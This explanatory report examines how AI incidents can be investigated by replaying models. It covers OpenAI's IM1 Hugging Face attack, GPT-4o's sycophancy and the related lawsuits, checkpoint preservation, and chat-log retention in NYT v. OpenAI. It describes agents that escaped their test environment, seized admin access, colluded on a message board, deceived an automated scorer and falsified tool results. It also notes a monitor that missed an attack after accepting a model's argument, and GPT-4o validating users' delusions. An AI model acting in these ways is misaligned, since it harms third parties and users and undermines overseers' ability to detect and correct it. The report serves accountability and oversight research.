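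The transcripts also cannot show how often such behaviour would recur. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Refusal may have been typical of IM1 in that situation, or it may have been rare, as the decision to stop was in one of Anthropic's incidents. Many agents never finished. A large share of them stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Resampling from each agent's last recorded step could have suggested what it would have submitted.

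Activations would have been most useful for investigating concealment. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the automated scorer but very rarely about hiding from people. An investigator with access to IM1 could have looked in its activations for signs of unwritten concern about being detected by people, although she would first have needed tools fitted to that model.

The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and 122 of the transcripts came from agents running on it. They could in principle have replayed those transcripts, but their report doesn't describe doing so. Results from Sol might not have applied to IM1, because OpenAI had trained the two models differently.

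### Containment against investigation

OpenAI had good reasons to shut IM1 down quickly. Agents had repeatedly escaped their test environment, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. OpenAI couldn't yet know what else the agents had left on its systems.

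According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had shut down the known workloads using IM1's model family and locked the weights by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference on IM1 and models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint that it had initially missed. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed other copies and began changing the encryption keys. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI deleted the weights, so a later replay should still be possible.

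Sealing a model protects against harm it might do with tools and a network connection, but some replays require no tools or network access. On a machine with no outside connection, an investigator could run a teacher-forced pass to read IM1's activations, or resample a single step and record the proposed command without executing it.

The remaining risk is that the weights could be stolen or misused once someone decrypts them. OpenAI could reduce this risk by allowing only a few named people to run the model on isolated hardware. In its public accounts, OpenAI doesn't explain why even its own researchers had no such arrangement. Some outside readers suspect that it wanted to protect trade secrets. OpenAI did redact details of IM1's training from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property, but that doesn't show that it sealed the model for the same reason.

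### Testing whether the records were complete

To check how much of the attack their transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding file transfers. They had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had posted each message. A message with no matching action meant a transcript was missing or incomplete.

The investigators first ran this test on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could match only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%. It then searched for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Without the test, the investigators might have based their conclusions on a minority of the activity.

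With the larger set, the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. For six others it probably identified the agent but not the action, and one remained unexplained. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the board's activity. Finding 93 of 100 sampled messages is consistent with true coverage of about 86 to 97%.

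The test can't detect messages that are missing from the board's record. Agents also communicated through other channels, though OpenAI estimates that this record holds at least 95% of what they exchanged through the package server. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access that they could feasibly have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw no successful deletions, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

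An earlier board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

### Missing times and missing passages

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by running a date command, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the known times around them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so errors are probably larger in long stretches without any.

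These errors matter for replays because each agent's environment included all the others. If an investigator resamples an agent beyond its next visit to the board, she has to supply the messages that were there at that moment. Agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, or six to seven a minute, so a five-minute error could wrongly add or omit more than 30 messages.

Other gaps came from resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which agents ran their commands. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote that it saw messages it didn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also end too early.

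A reset removes the same passage from the log and the model's context, so a replay from the remaining log should still give the model the input it received after the reset. However, an investigator can't replay the missing passage, and if she relies on the transcript alone, she may conclude that the agent never took the actions in that passage.

### When the log is false

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true share is probably higher, and they can't rule out subtler falsification.

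A replay based on such a log can still be valid evidence about the model. The agents received the same false results that the transcripts contain, so a teacher-forced pass would correctly reproduce what the model computed after reading them. But the log is unreliable evidence of what happened outside the model. An investigator who rebuilds the files and services from it may create a situation that never existed, and a language model that uses the log to simulate tools may repeat the error. Even an exact reproduction wouldn't reveal the error, because the false result is part of the input in both the original run and the replay.

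An investigator needs records that the agent couldn't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system. The victim's logs can also help. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 events from its own logs, although the agents had gained control of parts of its systems too.

OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI may have meant that no agent rewrote earlier entries, and the investigators also found no evidence of this.

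### A participant as the analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They say the investigation would otherwise have been impossible in the time they had.

Sol made serious mistakes. It left a lot of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

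The greater risk comes from Sol having taken part in the attack. A model that cooperates with other agents against its instructions might also protect them in its analysis, and reading their messages could make this more likely. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have detected any. This problem could particularly affect their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, which depends on Sol having reported such attempts.

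According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face investigated the attack with an unrelated model, GLM 5.2, after the safeguards of commercial models failed to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. GLM 5.2 is a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and Hugging Face ran it on its own hardware. An unrelated model is less likely to favour the agents, but it can still misread them. Investigators could test any analyst by hiding known examples of deception among the transcripts and counting how many it reports.

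### What METR had asked for

In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published a list of the access that outside investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. The investigators received some of this access:

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI granted |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and reproducing the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, provided for analysis |
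| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning but some gaps; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Yes, with nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | No |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to test their influence | No |

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the first message boards in May, most of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the question of how training produced the behaviour. The investigators couldn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

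### Was the investigation independent?

The investigators posted a summary on the forum LessWrong under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, and several commenters there objected to these terms. One considered the team far too small and criticised its lack of access to IM1 and its reliance on Sol. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators again. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law for serious incidents. A third thought that METR should have withdrawn when it couldn't examine how the agents first began to cooperate. A reply pointed out that root causes had been out of scope.

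Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about dependence. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting, editing and redacting. They still stand by their conclusions and consider the arrangement a good precedent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators kept the right to say whether it had removed anything important, and they report no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

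That statement covers only what they saw. The stronger argument in their favour is that they measured the gaps in their evidence, published the result and got better data because of it. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice. But the critics are right that neither extra visits nor more transcripts could replace access to IM1.

### What OpenAI did with the stored transcripts

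OpenAI studied the causes itself, using records from both training and the tests. It reviewed millions of stored runs and found that, during a training run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which makes training a plausible cause. To confirm this, OpenAI would have to retrain a model without those rewards and see whether the behaviour became rarer.

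OpenAI also ran its monitors over stored transcripts, a kind of replay that doesn't need the original model. It concluded that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved this monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the monitor may do less well on a new kind of attack. A second system, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. OpenAI can't tell from the stored transcripts whether IM1 would have given up after being blocked or looked for another way in.

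In a new evaluation, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt it uses for customers could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI doesn't state which model it tested, so the result doesn't show how IM1 would have responded. It also changed the harness and prompt together, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

OpenAI says it will re-enable models one workload at a time, with monitoring and restrictions on their environment and network access. It doesn't say whether IM1 will be among them. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have given outside investigators access to the model.

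## GPT-4o: investigating a model that was changed and then withdrawn

OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for several sets of weights. It launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024, updated it repeatedly, and withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, families were suing the company over conversations in which GPT-4o had allegedly encouraged delusions and suicide. An investigator who wants to replay one of those conversations has to find out which version produced it and whether OpenAI still has that version.

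### One name, several sets of weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year. Each involved new post-training, in which a developer adjusts a trained base model with example answers and reinforcement learning. Each update therefore produced new weights, although users saw the same model name.

An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough to act, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An investigator with a conversation from that week would have to choose between several combinations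 of weights and prompt:

| Period in April 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Previous version | Original |
| 24 to 25 April | Either version, during the rollout | Original |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | Updated version | Original |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | Updated version | Changed |
| 28 to about 29 April | Either version, during the rollback | Not stated |
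| After the rollback | Previous version | Not stated |

Someone who used GPT-4o on 23 April, 26 April and early on 28 April could have received answers from three different configurations. During the rollout and the rollback, even the exact time of a message wouldn't be enough to tell which weights had produced the answer, so the investigator would need a version identifier stored with each answer.

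OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, around the release of GPT-5. It restored the model for paying subscribers after users objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model again and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but developers can still use it through the API, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. An outsider can therefore resample a conversation, but can't assume that the API runs the weights ChatGPT used on the day of the conversation. The API is especially unlikely to offer the April update, since OpenAI rolled it back. The outsider would also have to supply ChatGPT's system prompt and whatever its memory feature had added about the user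 from earlier conversations.

### How OpenAI explained the April update

OpenAI could roll back the update because it had kept the previous version. Its researchers could have given both versions the same prompts and compared the answers, but OpenAI's posts don't describe such a test. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users.

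In its post of 2 May, OpenAI gave a more complicated explanation, which it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

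Researchers could test this explanation by training versions with each combination of changes and measuring how often each version endorses a user's false belief. For two changes, the interaction is

r(both) − r(feedback only) − r(memory only) + r(neither)

where r is the rate for each version. Suppose the rates are 10% with neither change, 12% with the feedback change, 13% with the memory change and 40% with both. If the effects simply added up, the combined version would reach 15%, so the interaction accounts for the other 25 percentage points. Testing three changes in this way takes eight versions. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before it combines them, so it may already have trained some of these versions. If it kept them, it could run the comparison at much lower cost.

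Part of the role of memory is easier to test because it requires no training. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect. A researcher with the April checkpoint could delete the remembered details from a transcript, resample the model's responses, and compare how often they were sycophantic with and without those details.

Comparing model versions reveals only the differences that someone tests for. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI then began adding one. If it still has the checkpoints from all the major updates, it can run the new test on each to find out when the sycophancy began. The answer could matter in court, because the plaintiffs'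 lawyers claim that GPT-4o was dangerous from the start.

### What the lawsuits have asked for

By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The cases don't all concern GPT-4o. The teenager in the most recent suit had the disputed conversations in March and April 2026, after OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT.

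San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) began the coordination by joining 12 cases on 3 February. In a memorandum supporting the request, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that the eight original cases all involved GPT-4o, harms from April 2025 onwards, and "the same version of that product". That description may be precise enough to show that the cases belong together, but a replay would need the specific weights each plaintiff used. ChatGPT ran at least two sets of GPT-4o weights in April 2025 alone, and an experiment on one might not apply to a plaintiff who had used the other.

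The plaintiffs' main evidence about the model's behaviour is the conversations. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the teenager's father reports that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Anyone with the transcripts can check that count, but it doesn't show who introduced the theme or whether ChatGPT would have returned to it with another user.

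Some plaintiffs have to ask OpenAI for the chat logs. In April 2026, a woman sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had fed the delusions of a former partner who was stalking her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked the court to make OpenAI preserve and hand over the man's complete chat logs and account records. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that the judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the logs by 17 April.

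The same application alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards that had required the system to reject false premises. The claim is about a difference between versions, so replays would be well suited to testing it. An expert could give the man's messages to versions from before and after the alleged change and count how often each corrected him. A similar question arises in a related federal case over a killing and a suicide, where Courthouse News quotes the judge as saying that one issue is whether the model encourages delusions and paranoia instead of guarding against them.

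As of early December 2026, no plaintiff appears to have publicly asked a court to make OpenAI preserve GPT-4o's weights, and no court appears to have ordered it. Lawyers may have dealt with this in private letters or sealed filings. Parties to a US lawsuit generally have to preserve relevant evidence even without a court order, but it's unclear whether that duty covers every superseded checkpoint of a model, particularly one that OpenAI used for only a few days.

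The timing may have played a part. The February order paused the 12 cases until a new judge took over and barred the parties from filing motions about discovery, the process in which each side demands evidence from the other. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days later. If the pause was still in force, the plaintiffs in those cases couldn't have filed such a motion over the withdrawal, though the order still required them to negotiate about outstanding requests.

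Many plaintiffs also wanted the model withdrawn. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) called the withdrawal an important victory and didn't mention keeping a copy as evidence. OpenAI can deny users access to the model and still keep a copy for expert witnesses.

### What is lost without the checkpoint

Suppose that OpenAI has deleted the April version, and an expert witness has a complete transcript in which it told a user that his neighbours really were spying on him. She can no longer obtain:

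- **Token probabilities.** The model may have been 95% likely to begin its answer with "You're right", or it may have been 2% likely and the user was unlucky. The transcript looks the same in both cases.
- **Activations.** She can't look for signs that the model had registered the user as delusional while it agreed with him.
- **Rates under resampling.** She can't count how often the model would have agreed, or find the turn at which agreement became likely.
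- **Causal tests.** She can't remove a remembered detail, a line of the system prompt or the model's earlier flattery to see whether the answer changes.
- **Attribution to training data.** She can't calculate which training examples made the answer more likely.

One common method of attribution, the influence function, estimates the effect of giving a training example z slightly more weight:

influence of z ≈ ∇ log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log p(z)

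The gradients (∇) describe how each log-probability would respond to a small change in each weight, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. All three terms have to be computed at a particular set of weights, so she can't compute them from the training data alone. If OpenAI kept the data, she could still search it for similar conversations or for thumbs-up ratings on similar answers. She would find possible causes this way, but she couldn't measure their effect on this answer.

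Deleting the checkpoint could also hurt OpenAI. If the company wanted to argue that the harmful answer had a probability below 1 in 10,000, it could resample the conversation about 30,000 times. Finding no such answer would support the claim with 95% confidence. Without the checkpoint, it would have to rely on how often such answers appear in its stored conversations, few of which would resemble this one.

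Even with the checkpoint, the expert couldn't replay the user. If the model had disagreed with him in the first week, he would have written something different in the second. She could have another language model play his part, but nobody could check whether he would have responded the same way. Replays can therefore show how readily GPT-4o gave harmful answers at each recorded turn, but other evidence, such as medical records and testimony, is needed to judge whether he would have come to less harm with a different model.

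### What the transcripts can still show

A transcript is direct evidence of what the model wrote and what the user had told it beforehand, which may be enough for some legal questions. For example, a reader can see whether ChatGPT suggested getting help after the user mentioned suicide or continued the conversation as before.

OpenAI could also learn about a deleted version from that version's stored conversations with many users. The April rollout was a natural experiment, because for about a day some people had the new weights while others still had the old ones. Researchers could take messages that expressed a false belief and compare how often each version endorsed it. If the rate rose from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 such messages per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. They would also need the version identifier for each answer, and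 would have to check that the rollout hadn't reached some kinds of user first. The method works only while OpenAI keeps the chat logs.

A developer can also run new safety monitors over old transcripts, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic did this for its own incidents and found that classifiers built for another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main ones. But a new monitor that read the models' chains of thought missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that its environment wasn't real. Similarly, a monitor that reads months of messages in which a delusional user and the model both treat the spying neighbours as real may come to accept the premise, so it would be worth having it judge short excerpts as well.

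### How far a successor can stand in

If the responsible model no longer exists, an investigator might try the transcript on a newer one, but the result can be misleading. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, it still had the original model to compare with newer ones. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

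An investigator with only a newer model would have found that the behaviour was possible, since ten runs at a 30% rate give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. But she would have estimated its frequency at little more than a third of the true figure. This gap matters more for rare behaviour. If the original model did something in 2% of runs, and the successor's rate was lower by the same factor, 150 runs would miss it about a third of the time on the successor, compared with 5% on the original.

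These figures come from one exercise, so they can't serve as a general conversion rate. Both newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The three models are still easier to compare than most, because they came from the same developer and faced the same test.

A successor will tend to show less of the behaviour that people complained about, though how much less is harder to predict. Developers train new models to avoid the known faults of old ones, and Anthropic suspects that this is why its newer models reason with less bias. OpenAI likewise started testing for sycophancy after the April update. Wang and colleagues' reconstructions of agent incidents also suggest this, since 23 of their replications succeeded only after they tried older or weaker models.

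A successor model can sound like GPT-4o and still be a poor substitute for it in a replay. When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it used feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, and ChatGPT now offers styles such as "Friendly". An investigator who chose that style could get answers that sound like GPT-4o's, but they would come from a model with different weights and training.

If she can run several candidates herself, she can measure how well each one predicts the recorded answers. A teacher-forced pass gives the average log-probability

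(1/N) Σ log p(recorded token | everything before it)

for an answer of N tokens. If the candidates divide text into tokens differently, she should divide by the number of characters instead. The candidate with the highest score is the best match for the wording. It could still behave differently at the decisive point, because a few important words have little effect on the average over a long conversation.

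The best substitute for the April update would probably be the version of GPT-4o that came just before it. The two presumably resembled each other more than either resembles GPT-5.2, and OpenAI had good reason to keep the earlier version, which it went back to. If OpenAI also kept the training data and reward signals, it could repeat the update and produce a model very similar to the lost one.

A result from a successor is most useful when the harmful behaviour returns, because it shows that the problem also affects a newer model, which may still have users. If the successor gives a safe answer, the investigator learns very little about the old model.

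### Who keeps old weights

In November 2025, Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses heavily within the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge is valuable to investigators because released models are the most likely to harm the public, but it doesn't clearly cover every model that might cause an incident. For example, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January 2026. Anthropic could still run that checkpoint eight months later, although the pledge may not have required the company to keep it.

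The pledge also covers only the weights, not everything else needed to run them as before. Anthropic's 2025 quality bugs came from routing, configuration and a compiler, not from the weights, so an investigator with only the archived weights would have got normal answers. Keeping the weights also doesn't give outsiders a right to use them. For example, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack still seems to exist, but OpenAI has sealed it.

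In its announcements about retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI didn't say what will happen to the weights. It must keep at least one version for as long as it offers GPT-4o through its API. It isn't publicly known whether the company kept the sycophantic version from April 2025. That version has little commercial value, so it is an obvious candidate for deletion, but it may be the most important one for the lawsuits.

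If a model's weights are available for download, as with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, preservation doesn't depend on the developer's promises. The investigator would still have to show that the downloaded copy matches the model involved in the incident, since the developer's own chat service may run a later or compressed version.

Storing a model costs little compared with training it. At $23 per terabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage, a 2-terabyte copy of a trillion-parameter model costs about $550 a year to store, and a hundred such checkpoints cost about $55,000. A developer that saves thousands of checkpoints during training would have to choose which ones to keep, but it could easily afford to store every version it released to users.

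Serving an old model to the public is much more expensive. Holding those 2 terabytes in memory takes 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, that costs $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, even if hardly anyone uses the model. Heavy use requires more copies, and engineers have to keep the old software working on new chips. An investigator doesn't need a permanent public service and could load the archived model for a week for about $10,500.

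The risk of theft is a better reason for caution. Every copy is another target, and thieves could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards, which could be very dangerous if the model has strong hacking skills. An old chat model is probably worth less to criminals, but some people were so attached to GPT-4o that many might use a leaked copy, including vulnerable people. A developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the archive, keeping it offline and requiring several people to approve access. An offline copy is easier to protect than a model that runs on thousands of servers.

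### Models that never stop changing

GPT-4o changed in a few large steps, so OpenAI could keep every released version. Some systems instead update their weights continually, for example after each batch of user feedback. If such a system changed every minute, two messages in the same conversation could come from different weights, and saving a full copy after every update would be impractical.

The developer could save a full checkpoint occasionally and keep an ordered log of the updates in between. Each update follows the rule

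θ_t = U(θ_{t−1}, s_{t−1}, b_t, r_t)

where θ is the weights, s the optimiser state (running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each step), b the batch of training data and r the random seed. To recover the model that answered a user at 14:20 on a Wednesday, an investigator would load the last checkpoint before that time and apply the logged updates up to 14:20. She could then run a teacher-forced pass or resample as usual.

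In *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues developed this approach for people who train models and later find they didn't record something they need. A developer might log only the training loss, notice a strange jump halfway through, and want to see the activations around that point. Recording everything in advance would slow training. With hindsight logging, she adds the missing log statement afterwards and reruns only the relevant part from a checkpoint.

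While the model trains, their software, flor, saves checkpoints in the background and adjusts how often it does so to keep the slowdown within a limit, such as 7%. During the replay, it skips each block of training whose end result it has saved, unless the developer has added a log statement inside that block. Flor has to recompute values from within a block, such as activations, because they exist only while the block runs. It can divide the replay between machines, so that one loads the checkpoint from the end of epoch 24 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and reruns epoch 25 while others handle later epochs. Garcia and colleagues report that replays were orders of magnitude faster than training again from the start.

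Their work also shows how a checkpoint can be incomplete. The software may save the weights and optimiser state but miss the learning-rate scheduler, which changes the step size over time. Training resumed from this checkpoint would take steps of the wrong size. In such cases, flor starts the program from the beginning, loads the saved results of the slow blocks, and recomputes the quick parts that it didn't save. A developer that wants to reconstruct a deployed model should test its checkpoints in advance by resuming training from one and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

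Recomputing updates gives the original weights only if training is deterministic. When a model generates text, the investigator can limit the effect of rounding by feeding it the recorded tokens. Training has no equivalent safeguard. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a small rounding difference can grow over thousands of updates.

Determinism is also harder in training than in ordinary use. Training adds a backward pass to compute the gradients, and common kernels for this step use atomic adds, whose order can vary from run to run. The system also sums gradients across many GPUs, so a replay on a different number of GPUs may round differently. The replay must also use the same data order and random seeds. DeepSeek's deterministic kernels show that a developer can make at least the kernels deterministic at scale.

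An investigator can check a reconstruction by continuing the replay to the next saved checkpoint. If the weights match bit for bit, the weights in between are almost certainly right. If they don't match, the reconstruction is only an approximation. It might still be good enough to estimate how often the model endorses a delusion, particularly if the reconstructed and saved versions of that next checkpoint behave alike in tests, but it isn't precise enough to settle which of two nearly tied tokens the model favored.

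The developer can avoid the need for determinism by logging the result of each update instead of the inputs needed to reproduce it. For a trillion-parameter model, that could take up to 2 terabytes per update. Logging results becomes practical if the system freezes the main weights and changes only a small add-on. An add-on of 100 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes, so saving every version for a year would require about 105 terabytes at one update a minute.

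If all the weights change, the developer has to balance storage against replay length. A full training checkpoint includes the optimiser state as well as the weights, and in a common set-up it takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for this model. Weekly checkpoints would add 728 terabytes a year and leave up to 10,080 one-minute updates to replay. Daily checkpoints would shorten the longest replay to 1,440 updates but take seven times the storage.

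A log of training batches may also contain users' messages and ratings. If the developer deletes them at a user's request, it can no longer recompute the update that used them, or any later update before the next checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often limits this loss, as does saving the results of updates, although those results may retain traces of the deleted data.

ChatGPT's memory raises a simpler version of the same problem. It changes what the model receives about each user without changing the weights. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe it as a store of intimate personal details that fostered dependency. OpenAI could save each user's memory periodically and log every addition and deletion. Because the entries are text, an investigator could then reconstruct what was stored when any message was sent, without repeating training. She would also need a record of which entries ChatGPT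 had placed in the model's context for that message.

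## Keeping conversation logs: The New York Times v. OpenAI

An investigator with the right checkpoint still needs the conversation, and providers delete many conversations within weeks. The most detailed public account of what an AI company keeps comes from the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. A federal court in New York is handling it together with suits from several other news publishers. The publishers want ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduces their articles.

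### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, the company still hadn't said whether it would. In her *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

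According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. It also did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to its users. Wang refused two days later. At a hearing described in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), she stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the data would stay out of public view. OpenAI then filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that nothing in the record justified such a sweeping measure. Stein upheld the order on 26 June.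 According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he relied on a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

People also delete chats for innocent reasons, so the inference doesn't establish how much evidence was at risk. The inference is probably stronger for AI incidents, since someone who used a chatbot to stalk or defraud another person has an obvious motive to delete the conversation.

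OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. Both sides agreed to the terms in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI has to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep saving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users are. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can open the stored data.

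### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read logs that OpenAI had routinely kept. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They eventually accepted a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs.

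OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It offered instead to search the sample and produce only the chats that might contain the publishers' text. OpenAI argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006% of the conversations, or 1,200 out of 20 million, could support their claim. It also argued that no court would make Google surrender millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a confidentiality order.

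In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs after removing personal details. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the privacy objection. There is a good argument for giving investigators the full sample, because a search by the company under investigation can miss relevant records without anyone noticing. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts OpenAI first selected covered only about 30% of the attack.

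OpenAI delivered the logs on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. These details come from a motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed in July, so they are one side's account, though the motion cites transcripts of the hearings.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million anonymous conversations (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). The conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They may therefore show what the model did without the filter, which a replay on today's service couldn't show.

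### What the missing logs could change

In their motion, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations and virtually all its API logs after the first lawsuit. They also allege that OpenAI replaced over a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

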